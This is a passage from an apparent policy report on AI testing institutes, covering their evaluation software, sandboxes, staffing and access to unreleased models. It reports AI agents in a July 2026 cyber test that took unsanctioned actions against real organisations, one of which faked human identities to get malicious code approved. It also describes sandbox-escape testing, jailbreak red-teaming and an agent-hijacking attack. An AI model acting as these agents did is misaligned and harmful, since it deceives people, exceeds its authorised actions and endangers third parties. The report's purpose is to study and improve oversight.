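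The network had also relied on an earlier American draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The first two parts of AI 800-2, on choosing tests and running them, correspond to the network's document, which cites it throughout. AI 800-2 also has a third part on analysing and reporting results, so evaluators get more help from using both documents. A national agency wrote a draft in its own area of expertise, and ten members could then build on it. An interim body could work faster this way than by starting from scratch.

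The statistical methods behind these documents may outlast most of the procedures, because they can be applied to new tests as easily as to old ones, as long as the new tests still produce scores for individual tasks. NIST added a companion document, AI 800-3, in February 2026 and illustrated it with results from 22 AI models on three tests. NIST uses a type of multilevel model that can account for some questions being harder than others. In the third exercise, UK AISI used a related approach, HiBayES, to separate the effects of the AI model, the test and the settings.

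### Tasks, solvers and scorers in Inspect

UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect* guide explains that each task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers or marking instructions. The solver produces the model's answer, either by sending the model a single request or by running an agent through many steps. The scorer checks the model's answer against the correct answers or marking instructions.

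In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the dataset describes each computer and gives the text hidden on it, called the flag. The solver lets an agent enter commands, see the results and try again, and submit up to three answers. The scorer gives a pass if the flag appears in the answer. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from the evaluator's own system.

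If the flags leak, the evaluator can replace the dataset and keep the solver, scorer and sandbox. To try a better scaffold, the evaluator changes only the solver. The model name is a separate setting, and Inspect can connect to more than 20 providers. If each combination of model and test needed its own program, a team with 10 models and 20 tests would have to write 200. With interchangeable parts, it needs 10 model connections and 20 task descriptions, and many of these already exist.

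The parts remain interchangeable only while new tests resemble the old ones. A scorer that searches for a flag cannot assess whether a model has written a convincing scientific plan. Even in mathematics, a program that compares text would reject "3 + 2x" if the stored answer was "2x + 3", so Inspect's guide shows how to use another model to check whether the two are equivalent. The evaluator then has to check that model's results.

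The AI evaluator Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its own software and now builds all new evaluations with Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted it too, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. More than 240 people have contributed code to it.

UK AISI and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, which Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, created. A separate collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload the logs that show them. Restricting who can contribute code probably makes quality control easier, but it leaves a few people responsible for tests that many organisations use.

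New versions of Inspect come out every few days. The package page for UK AISI's *Inspect* (2026) dates version 0.3.224 to 20 May 2026. The edition of Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) released on 25 September needs version 0.3.261 or later. If the developers skipped no numbers, they released at least 37 versions in 128 days, or about one every three and a half days. At that rate, they would release more than 400 versions in four years.

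A treaty therefore could not sensibly name a version of the software. An interim body would have to record which version produced each result and keep a working copy, so that it could repeat the test if a government disputed the outcome. Inspect's open licence would let the body continue with its own copy if UK AISI stopped development, but the body would still need programmers who understood the code and could update it when model providers made changes.

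### The Engineering Playbook

Evaluation software needs a lot of equipment and organisation around it. UK AISI spent two years building its own arrangements and published them in the Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026. The Playbook divides the work into five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing software, and "Isolate" covers how securely testers confine a model, depending on the danger. "Connect" manages requests to outside model providers and records their cost. "Run" gives researchers machines, data and computing power, and "Scale" covers supercomputers for the largest open-weight models.

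A new institute can adopt one layer or use all five as a plan for its own platform. This could save an interim body many early mistakes, though it would have to supply the machines and people itself. UK AISI calls the release "a snapshot" and intends to keep revising it. The division into layers may well outlast the programs in them, because any testing body will need to confine models and keep track of its work.

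### Shared mistakes

Shared procedures can also keep outdated practices in use. The network produced its first best-practice document 20 months after its first meeting. At the slower of METR's two doubling rates, the length of software tasks that models could handle grew about 24-fold in that time. An institute that had to wait for ten members before changing its methods would often test new models with outdated ones.

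The institutes have avoided this so far partly because their agreements are voluntary. They replaced chatbot prompts with agent tasks within five months, and during the third exercise they rewrote the AI judges' instructions when the first version produced confusing results. UK AISI did not have to ask the network before changing its protocols in August 2026. An interim body could lose this freedom if its members had to approve every procedure, but it could keep most of that freedom by letting its staff decide details such as token limits and software.

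Shared software creates a different problem, because everyone who uses it starts with the same default settings. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator chooses another model. The institutes used a separate model as the judge in their second exercise to avoid bias, but a less experienced evaluator might leave the default unchanged.

Institutes that use the same program can also make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. In the first exercise, the members noticed the fault in Singapore's mathematics score because the other two institutes got different results. If all three had run Singapore's original code, they would probably have agreed on about 90% for a model that could score 96%. An interim body could reduce this risk by repeating some of its tests with independently written software, much as the OPCW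 requires two techniques to identify a chemical. It would then have to pay to maintain both programs and investigate every difference in their results.

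## Staff and secure test environments at the UK and US AI institutes

To find out why two programs give different results, a testing body needs people who understand both and a safe place to rerun the model. In June 2023 the British government's technology department employed one AI researcher, according to UK AISI, but by the following May the new institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The Iraq inspectorate had grown at a similar pace, to 43 core staff after about a year. By May 2026 UK AISI had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

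Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and the government's 2025 grant at £240 million. CAISI, its American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year. The British budget is nearly nine times as large at the exchange rate in the New York Times report. It comes to about £660,000 per employee, so much of it probably pays for things other than salaries, such as computing and research grants.

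At £66 million a year, the £240 million would last just over three and a half years. An interim body with a single grant of that size would have run out of money shortly before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million. This would pay for almost two more years at the same rate.

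### Hiring specialists into government

The UK civil service normally hires through open competition, which takes time, but the AI specialists UK AISI wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying. In 2024, the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

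The law already allowed exceptions to open competition, and the Commission and the institute tried a new way of using them, called Class Approvals. The Commission approves a type of job and a way of filling it, including technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute can then hire a small number of people within those limits. The Commission monitors how the institute uses the approvals and publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts. It later let the department make more such appointments and offered the same arrangement to other organisations. An interim AI body would benefit from setting up a similar procedure when it is founded, because it could keep using the procedure however often its staff change.

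The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, but it doesn't give the length of the contracts. UK AISI also uses secondments and consultants. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists no salaries, contract lengths or turnover rate, though it does explain how the institute makes up technical salaries. AISI pays a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97% of the base salary to the employee's pension. If B is the base salary and A the allowance, the pension contribution as a share of total pay is

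0.2897 × B / (B + A)

The pension contribution would be worth about 14% of total pay if the allowance equaled the base salary, and about 10% if the allowance were twice the base salary. The generous pension is therefore a smaller share of pay in the jobs that need the largest allowances to compete with industry.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still pays less than the private sector. It attracts people partly with access to unreleased models and the freedom to do research without supporting a product. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. If developers stopped sharing their models, the institute would lose models to test and one of its main attractions for staff.

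### Changes at the top

Without a turnover rate, named departures are the best available guide to how long people stay at UK AISI, though most of those named were leaders. Oliver Ilott was its director in November 2024 and Adam Beaumont in December 2025. By November 2026 it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

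In May 2024 the institute named Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield, Yarin Gal and Jade Leung as its research leadership. Its careers page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

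If three of four leaders give up their posts within two and a half years, the annual loss d follows from

(1 − d)^2.5 = 0.25

which gives about 43% a year. Four people are far too few to estimate how many of the other employees leave, and leaders may receive more outside offers than most. But the figure shows that a young testing body can lose its founders much sooner than the test-ban commission's seven-year limit would require.

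Some of them have stayed in or close to government, so their knowledge is still available. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, which Ilott was to lead, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). But Antony Declercq, who worked on the design of AI security regulation as the institute's head of institutional strategy, is now at a research organisation (RAND's *Antony Declercq* describes his career). An interim international body would find it harder to keep access to its former leaders, because it would have no other ministries to move them to.

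### Skills that carry over between models

CAISI's testers used both old and new skills on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new security faults, which they at first thought attackers could not exploit because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined the faults with a way of hijacking an AI agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

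The team had experts in ordinary computer security as well as in AI agents. The security experts' skills predate ChatGPT Agent and would also be useful for testing its successors. CAISI had also received early access, which helped the testers understand how the product was built. They would have to learn that again whenever OpenAI changed the design.

UK AISI has more evidence that a skill can stay useful when the model changes. Davies's red team simulates attacks on AI systems by trying to get models to give dangerous answers despite their safeguards. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The team needed about six hours when it tested OpenAI's newest chatbot in 2026. Developers try to fix each weakness, so a particular trick may stop working within weeks, but the team has evidently found new ones.

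People who build tests also gain experience that outlasts the tests. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that the UK institute spent thousands of hours building its first test suites and used them on 16 models within a year. METR's and Epoch's experience suggests that most such suites soon become too easy for newer models, but the people who built them will still know how to plan a realistic task and spot a faulty one.

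Experienced staff can also rely on an old judgement for too long. UK AISI had decided that the benefits of open internet access in its cyber tests outweighed the risks. That seemed acceptable with earlier models, but the institute later admitted that it had not reconsidered the decision quickly enough as models improved. With each new generation of models, testers may therefore need to update their knowledge of what models are likely to do, even if their technical skills are still current.

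### Automating the evaluators' work

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November 2026, call technical staff UK AISI's "most critical asset". They warn the institute against overstretching these staff with tasks such as funding research or introducing AI into public services. But if AI systems could do most of the evaluators' work, an interim body might not need to keep such a large staff for years.

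Evaluators have already automated many of the steps. Davies's team uses an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of questions, more than any team could write by hand in a reasonable time. In 2026 UK AISI released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps staff follow an agent's work through long records. In July, according to an AISI case study, the institute's engineers also used leading AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform.

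These tools help most with running tests and reading the results. OpenAI and METR both found that AI models were weak at building tests or test environments. When UK AISI investigated its own cyber tests in the summer of 2026, it combined automated scanning of the records with manual analysis by experts.

Automation can still make a given staff more productive. If tools take over a share s of the work and need no supervision, the same people can do

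1 / (1 − s)

times as much as before. If the tools took over 80% of the work, this would be a fivefold increase. But suppose the work of building tests grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The fivefold gain would then be used up after

131 × log₂(5) ≈ 304 days

or about ten months. To keep up for longer, the institute would have to automate more of the remaining fifth, which would probably include the design of new tests and judgements about what a result means.

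Relying on AI models also makes an evaluator dependent on the companies whose models it tests. For example, UK AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models during the July incident. A team that relied on them to read its test records would have lost that help just when it had many records to review.

In late 2026, technical staff still seem to be the critical asset, at least those who design tests and judge the results. This is less clear for people who mainly run established tests. An interim body could hire fewer of them and spend the money on checking automated testing tools.

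### Buildings, clearances and computers

UK AISI works in an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square in London. Staff can also work from government offices in six other places, and occasionally from abroad, so many of their tasks evidently don't need a special building.

Some work requires a security clearance. UK AISI sees being able to use national security information as one advantage of government testing. An evaluator who knows what hostile states or terrorists are trying to do can design a more relevant test. But applicants usually need at least two years of recent UK residence for the two lower levels of vetting, and at least ten years for the highest.

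The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, and not every job requires vetting. But a specialist from abroad might spend two years on unclassified work before qualifying for even a lower clearance. Models would change a great deal in that time, so the specialist would have to keep learning to remain useful. Members of an international body would also have to accept one another's clearances or keep national secrets out of the shared tests.

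Computers have a less predictable useful life than buildings. They may still work after several years but be too slow or too few for current tests. In the summer of 2026 UK AISI reported that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Evaluators who kept an old limit on computing power to suit old machines might underestimate a new model's abilities.

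As an illustration, if the computing needed for a good test doubled every year, a centre that started with four times the capacity it needed would be fully used after two years. Renting computers would avoid some of this problem, but the body would need a supplier it could trust with sensitive tests. When a developer runs its own model and testers connect to it, the testers mostly need machines to run the environment the agent works in. They need far more hardware to run a large open-weight model themselves.

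### Isolated environments for agents

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, describes how the institute builds the isolated sandboxes in which agents run commands. The testing software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox, receives the model's requests and sends the commands in. This keeps the model and the test records separate from the sandbox.

Evaluators isolate the model more strongly for more dangerous tests. For ordinary tests they can use containers, lightweight enclosures that share the host computer's operating system. For high-risk tests, UK AISI recommends virtual machines, each of which imitates a complete computer. Evaluators also decide which tools the model gets, how well to protect the host computer and which outside networks the model can reach. A sandbox that is very secure in one of these respects can still be insecure in another.

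UK AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the toolkit, so a weakness in it could affect all of them. In 2025, UK AISI already expected that agents might one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

In March 2026 UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Evaluators can use it to find out that a type of isolation is becoming too weak before they rely on it in a dangerous test. In April the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, guessed who was operating it and reconstructed part of the history of its research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings will probably also find it easier to recognise a test.

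### The security incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of a UK AISI cyber test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so their actions did not involve breaking out of the sandbox. The institute had also disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Both practices were common among evaluators.

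General security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions. Staff began reviewing the records within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They halted all related evaluations and, over the next few days, examined all 122 runs. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The table compares the parts of the test set-up in July with what UK AISI decided to do about them.

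| Part of the set-up | In July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Separated the agents from the institute's own systems | Kept |
| Internet access in cyber tests | Open by default | Detailed limits, and staff must justify any access |
| Monitoring | General, with an alarm after the event | Live monitoring that can flag or block an action |
| Task instructions | Wrong in some runs, so that the task seemed impossible | Extra checks that the intended solution works |
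| Limits on conduct | Relied partly on the model's own training | Tests assume that a model may exceed its instructions |

The institute could reuse more than the table shows. It already set detailed network limits in all its other evaluations and could extend them to the cyber tests. Staff could reconstruct what had happened from complete records of the runs. The institute also began auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

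The virtual machines held, but no agent in these tests tried to break out of them, so the incident doesn't show how well they would have withstood an attack. The isolation tools had been public for almost a year by then, which sets a minimum for their useful life but doesn't show how much longer they will be safe. Leaving the internet open had become unsafe sooner, even though the software was still working as designed.

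Evaluators have to plan for rare behaviour because they run so many tests. Suppose an agent goes beyond its instructions in one run out of a thousand. METR needs about 1,000 runs to test a model with its task suite, so the chance of at least one such event would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A small trial could easily miss the problem. Live monitoring would help in the full test, as long as it did not interrupt so many harmless runs that staff began to ignore it.

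### Tests after the incident

UK AISI was able to test again before it had rebuilt everything. On 28 September it published a new evaluation, run entirely in simulation, of whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed its instructions. The incident had led the institute to test this new question within two months. On 1 October, about nine weeks after stopping the cyber tests, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

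Testing the newest models also depended on developers providing them. On 12 October the British AI minister announced that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The resumption followed a dispute with the US government over access and was unrelated to the institute's security changes. Later that month the institute published its investigation into why the model behind most of the July actions had behaved as it did.

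The institute applied some of the lessons in its next big cyber test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Its staff spent five months building the network. They ran the test with the internet off and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

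A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in model use. The five months of staff time must have cost far more. By the time UK AISI first reported results from the test, it could no longer distinguish the very best models from one another. It can still separate them from weaker models, and its builders can reuse parts of the network.

The test also had a setup error. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models started with more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, although they had no login credentials. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside a network, but not whether they could get in from outside. UK AISI plans stronger isolation within the network and separate tests for models that start inside and outside it.

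UK AISI had promised better checks of its tasks after the July incident, but it still missed this error. The error caused no harm outside the test, partly because internet access was off. An interim body should probably expect such mistakes whenever its staff build something new, and choose isolation that limits the damage.

In light of these results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that standard, an interim body would need to replace some of its findings after about a year, even if it kept the staff and sandboxes that produced them.

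## Government access to unreleased AI models

A testing body needs a steady supply of new models to replace its old findings, and only the developers have them before release. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share an unreleased model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The institute relies on voluntary agreements instead. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked two leading developers to withhold their new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

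### Access agreements in practice

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what both sides intend to do. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on how to evaluate a model's abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

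British testers examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. By April 2026 UK AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Developers frequently give the US institute a different version of the model from the one the public will use, with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can see more of what the model can do with such a version, as in UK AISI's cyber tests, but a leak would be more dangerous, so confidentiality matters more than in an ordinary product test. The US agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other government agencies can take part.

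Confidentiality makes the results harder to check, because outside researchers cannot repeat a test without access to the model. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

The detailed terms of the British agreements do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether a developer can delay or edit a report. UK AISI's August 2026 disclosure of the unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests gives some indication, because it named the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The public had no access to the versions it tested. The Indian Express reported that one agent had created fake identities to pose as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website.

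The institute could therefore publish embarrassing findings about models that nobody else could examine. But both companies had disclosed similar incidents of their own in the weeks before, and the institute was also admitting mistakes. A report that surprised a developer just before an important release would be a harder test of the arrangement.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024 NIST presented the American agreements as building on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump later revoked the order, but the agreements continued. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He said of earlier rules that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

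CAISI stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff, and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers. Its other tasks changed more. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, they include searching for backdoors in foreign AI systems and resisting what the administration considers excessive regulation abroad.

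In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit its new instructions.

| Part of the arrangement | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Stated purpose | Measuring abilities and safety risks, and reducing the risks | National security, voluntary product improvements, knowledge of international competition |
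| Partners | UK institute, for feedback to developers | Experts from across the US government |

Companies evidently kept sharing models while the government changed its reasons for testing them. The arrangement also survived turnover in CAISI's leadership. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Chris Fall became director after his predecessor, Collin Burns, was reportedly out of the job within four days.

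By late November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This probably matters less than the 2025 change. An executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but for the time being it defined both terms the same way, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

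The institute's mandate would matter more to an international body. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An international body that relied on American results might therefore get good tests of hacking but fewer tests of less established dangers. The mandate also tells the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If the US government considered a testing treaty to be such regulation, the institute would have the job of opposing it, despite being the office with the most relevant expertise.

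### The interruption of autumn 2026

Much of what is known about the British institute's loss of access comes from two reports, by Politico on 24 September and The Telegraph on 11 October. The table shows how well established each event is.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI | Anthropic's announcement and a letter from UK AISI's director |
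| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Two unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official the next day |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed its decision | Press report, with no immediate comment from the US government or the two companies |
| 12 October | The British AI minister says UK AISI is testing the latest models | Public speech |

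Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. UK AISI was excluded from testing an Anthropic model before release for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic may also have been cautious because the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two of its models in June.

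Anthropic did not publicly explain why the British testers were excluded. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), its announcement said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. So at the beginning of September, one American developer was still sharing its most powerful model with the British testers.

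Politico traced the later request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* notes that both spoke anonymously. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either American agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British institute received it, or the government did not apply the policy consistently.

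A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to its story in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic had declined to comment to Politico. The British government played down the effect and said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. De Zoete had earlier written that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing major advances, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

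The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeated the Telegraph's report, but spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. In his speech the next day, Narayan said the government had worked with the United States and the developers "to retain access". He did not say that Britain had lost it, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

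Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays The Telegraph's claim that access to all three companies' models had been restored. UK AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which supports the claim about OpenAI. Apparently, no one has publicly confirmed that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

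Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The US government may have made its request earlier and withdrawn it on a different day. The report of the reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

Even a wait of 17 days could be too long. Suppose a developer finishes a model D days before release and an American review takes the first R of them. The British testers then have

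D − R days

If a model is ready three weeks before release and the American review takes 17 days, British testers have four days left. UK AISI plans one to two weeks for its automated tests alone, so a rule that American agencies go first could in practice rule out a proper British test. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, if the Americans were willing to share a model before they had finished protecting their own systems.

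The British government has continued to ask for cooperation since October. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he asked companies to be transparent and offered UK AISI's independent evaluations to help them. He also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

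### The White House accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of several technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, during the dispute with Britain. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes it as voluntary and, in the signatories' words, "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its most capable models during training and use, and to commission outside assessments. A committee of its board will receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any faults.

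The accord lists subjects that need safeguards, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems. It does not prescribe specific tests, so companies can change their testing methods without signing a new accord. But the companies choose and pay the assessors, and the accord gives government testers no right to examine a model.

Two weeks earlier, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had sent the Senate a letter about this kind of arrangement (ARI, 2026). They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary commitments but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted Congress to require independent audits and let states impose stricter rules.

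The administration has since moved slightly towards imposing obligations on developers. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force, a group with 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI, announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But the government will receive these reports only after incidents that testing before release might have prevented.

### Binding rules in Europe and the US states

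The European Commission, unlike UK AISI, can legally require developers to give it access to their models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents do not show whether the company is complying or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. If a company refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

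The EU AI Act does not specify which tests to use. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The Commission sets out the procedure for its own evaluations in separate implementing rules, much as the test-ban commission leaves equipment details to manuals. The EU can therefore adopt better tests without amending the Act. However, a developer may claim that its tests are state of the art when the Commission thinks they are outdated.

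These powers are less useful before release because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market. A developer that offers a model only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, might be able to argue that the Commission has no right to examine it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and does not give state officials a right to test models themselves. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer can change its tests by revising its framework, so the law should not go out of date when a test suite does.

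Illinois also has an audit law. An audit duty would stay useful longer if the statute let auditors choose the tests than if it named a test suite, which could become outdated within a year or two. If auditors chose the tests, lawmakers would have to make sure that they were competent and independent of the company.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Binding? | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
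| US institute's agreements | Government testers | No | Open, with room for rapid change |
| UK AISI's agreements | Government testers | No | Detailed terms apparently unpublished |
| White House accord | The company and assessors it hires | No | Open within listed subjects |
| EU AI Act | The company, and the Commission or its experts | Yes | State of the art |
| California's act | The company, with outsiders if it wishes | Yes | Set out in the company's own framework |

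The main weakness of the arrangements in the table is that they give few testers a dependable right to see a model before release. None of them seems likely to fail by prescribing an outdated test, whereas the computer export limits went out of date because they fixed a number. An interim body could copy the open wording of the European rules, but it would still need a state or a treaty to give it the power to enforce them.

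### Established habit or American consent

The autumn dispute could be good news for an interim body that hopes to build lasting legal habits, because the habit of access may have survived political pressure. UK AISI had tested models for about three years before the dispute, and its director wrote in September that it was in daily conversation with the companies. No developer publicly said it wanted to end the testing. By 12 October the institute was testing a new model, which suggests that the people and working arrangements were still in place.

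The other interpretation is that access depended on the consent of the US government. The British institute's good relations with Anthropic were not enough to get it access to Mythos 5.1. If the press reports are accurate, one White House office interrupted a practice of several years by asking two companies to wait, and Britain had to negotiate with Washington to restore it. Narayan seemed to accept this when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last. He replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

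The second interpretation fits the known events better. Nothing suggests that the developers' opinion of UK AISI changed between September and October, whereas the American position reportedly changed twice. CAISI's longer history is consistent with this interpretation. It shows that access can survive a new president and a new mandate when the developers' own government wants the tests.

The habit probably still helped, because UK AISI could resume testing soon after the political obstacle was gone, while a new institute would first have needed to agree on confidentiality and learn how each company provides its models. An interim body's working arrangements might therefore recover from a short interruption. After a long one, its testers would be out of practice with current models, and some might have left.

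One interruption in about three years is too little evidence for a reliable forecast, but it gives an idea of the risk. If interruptions occurred at random at that rate, the chance of none in W years would be

e^(−W/3)

Over a four-year wait like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chance would be about 26%. An interim body should probably plan for at least one interruption, even if it has good relations with developers.

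Agreements with the developers' home governments, like those the test-ban commission has with host countries, could reduce the risk. They would have to specify how long a national review may delay international testing, and what happens if the government thinks a model is too sensitive to share. The United States may refuse such terms, given Trump's opposition to international AI regulation. Without a binding treaty, it could also agree to them and later withdraw.

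Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI make itself less dependent on early access. It could, for example, help private evaluators meet common standards or develop ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. If early access were interrupted, an interim body could still do such work and test public models, but it would find some dangers only after people had started using the models.
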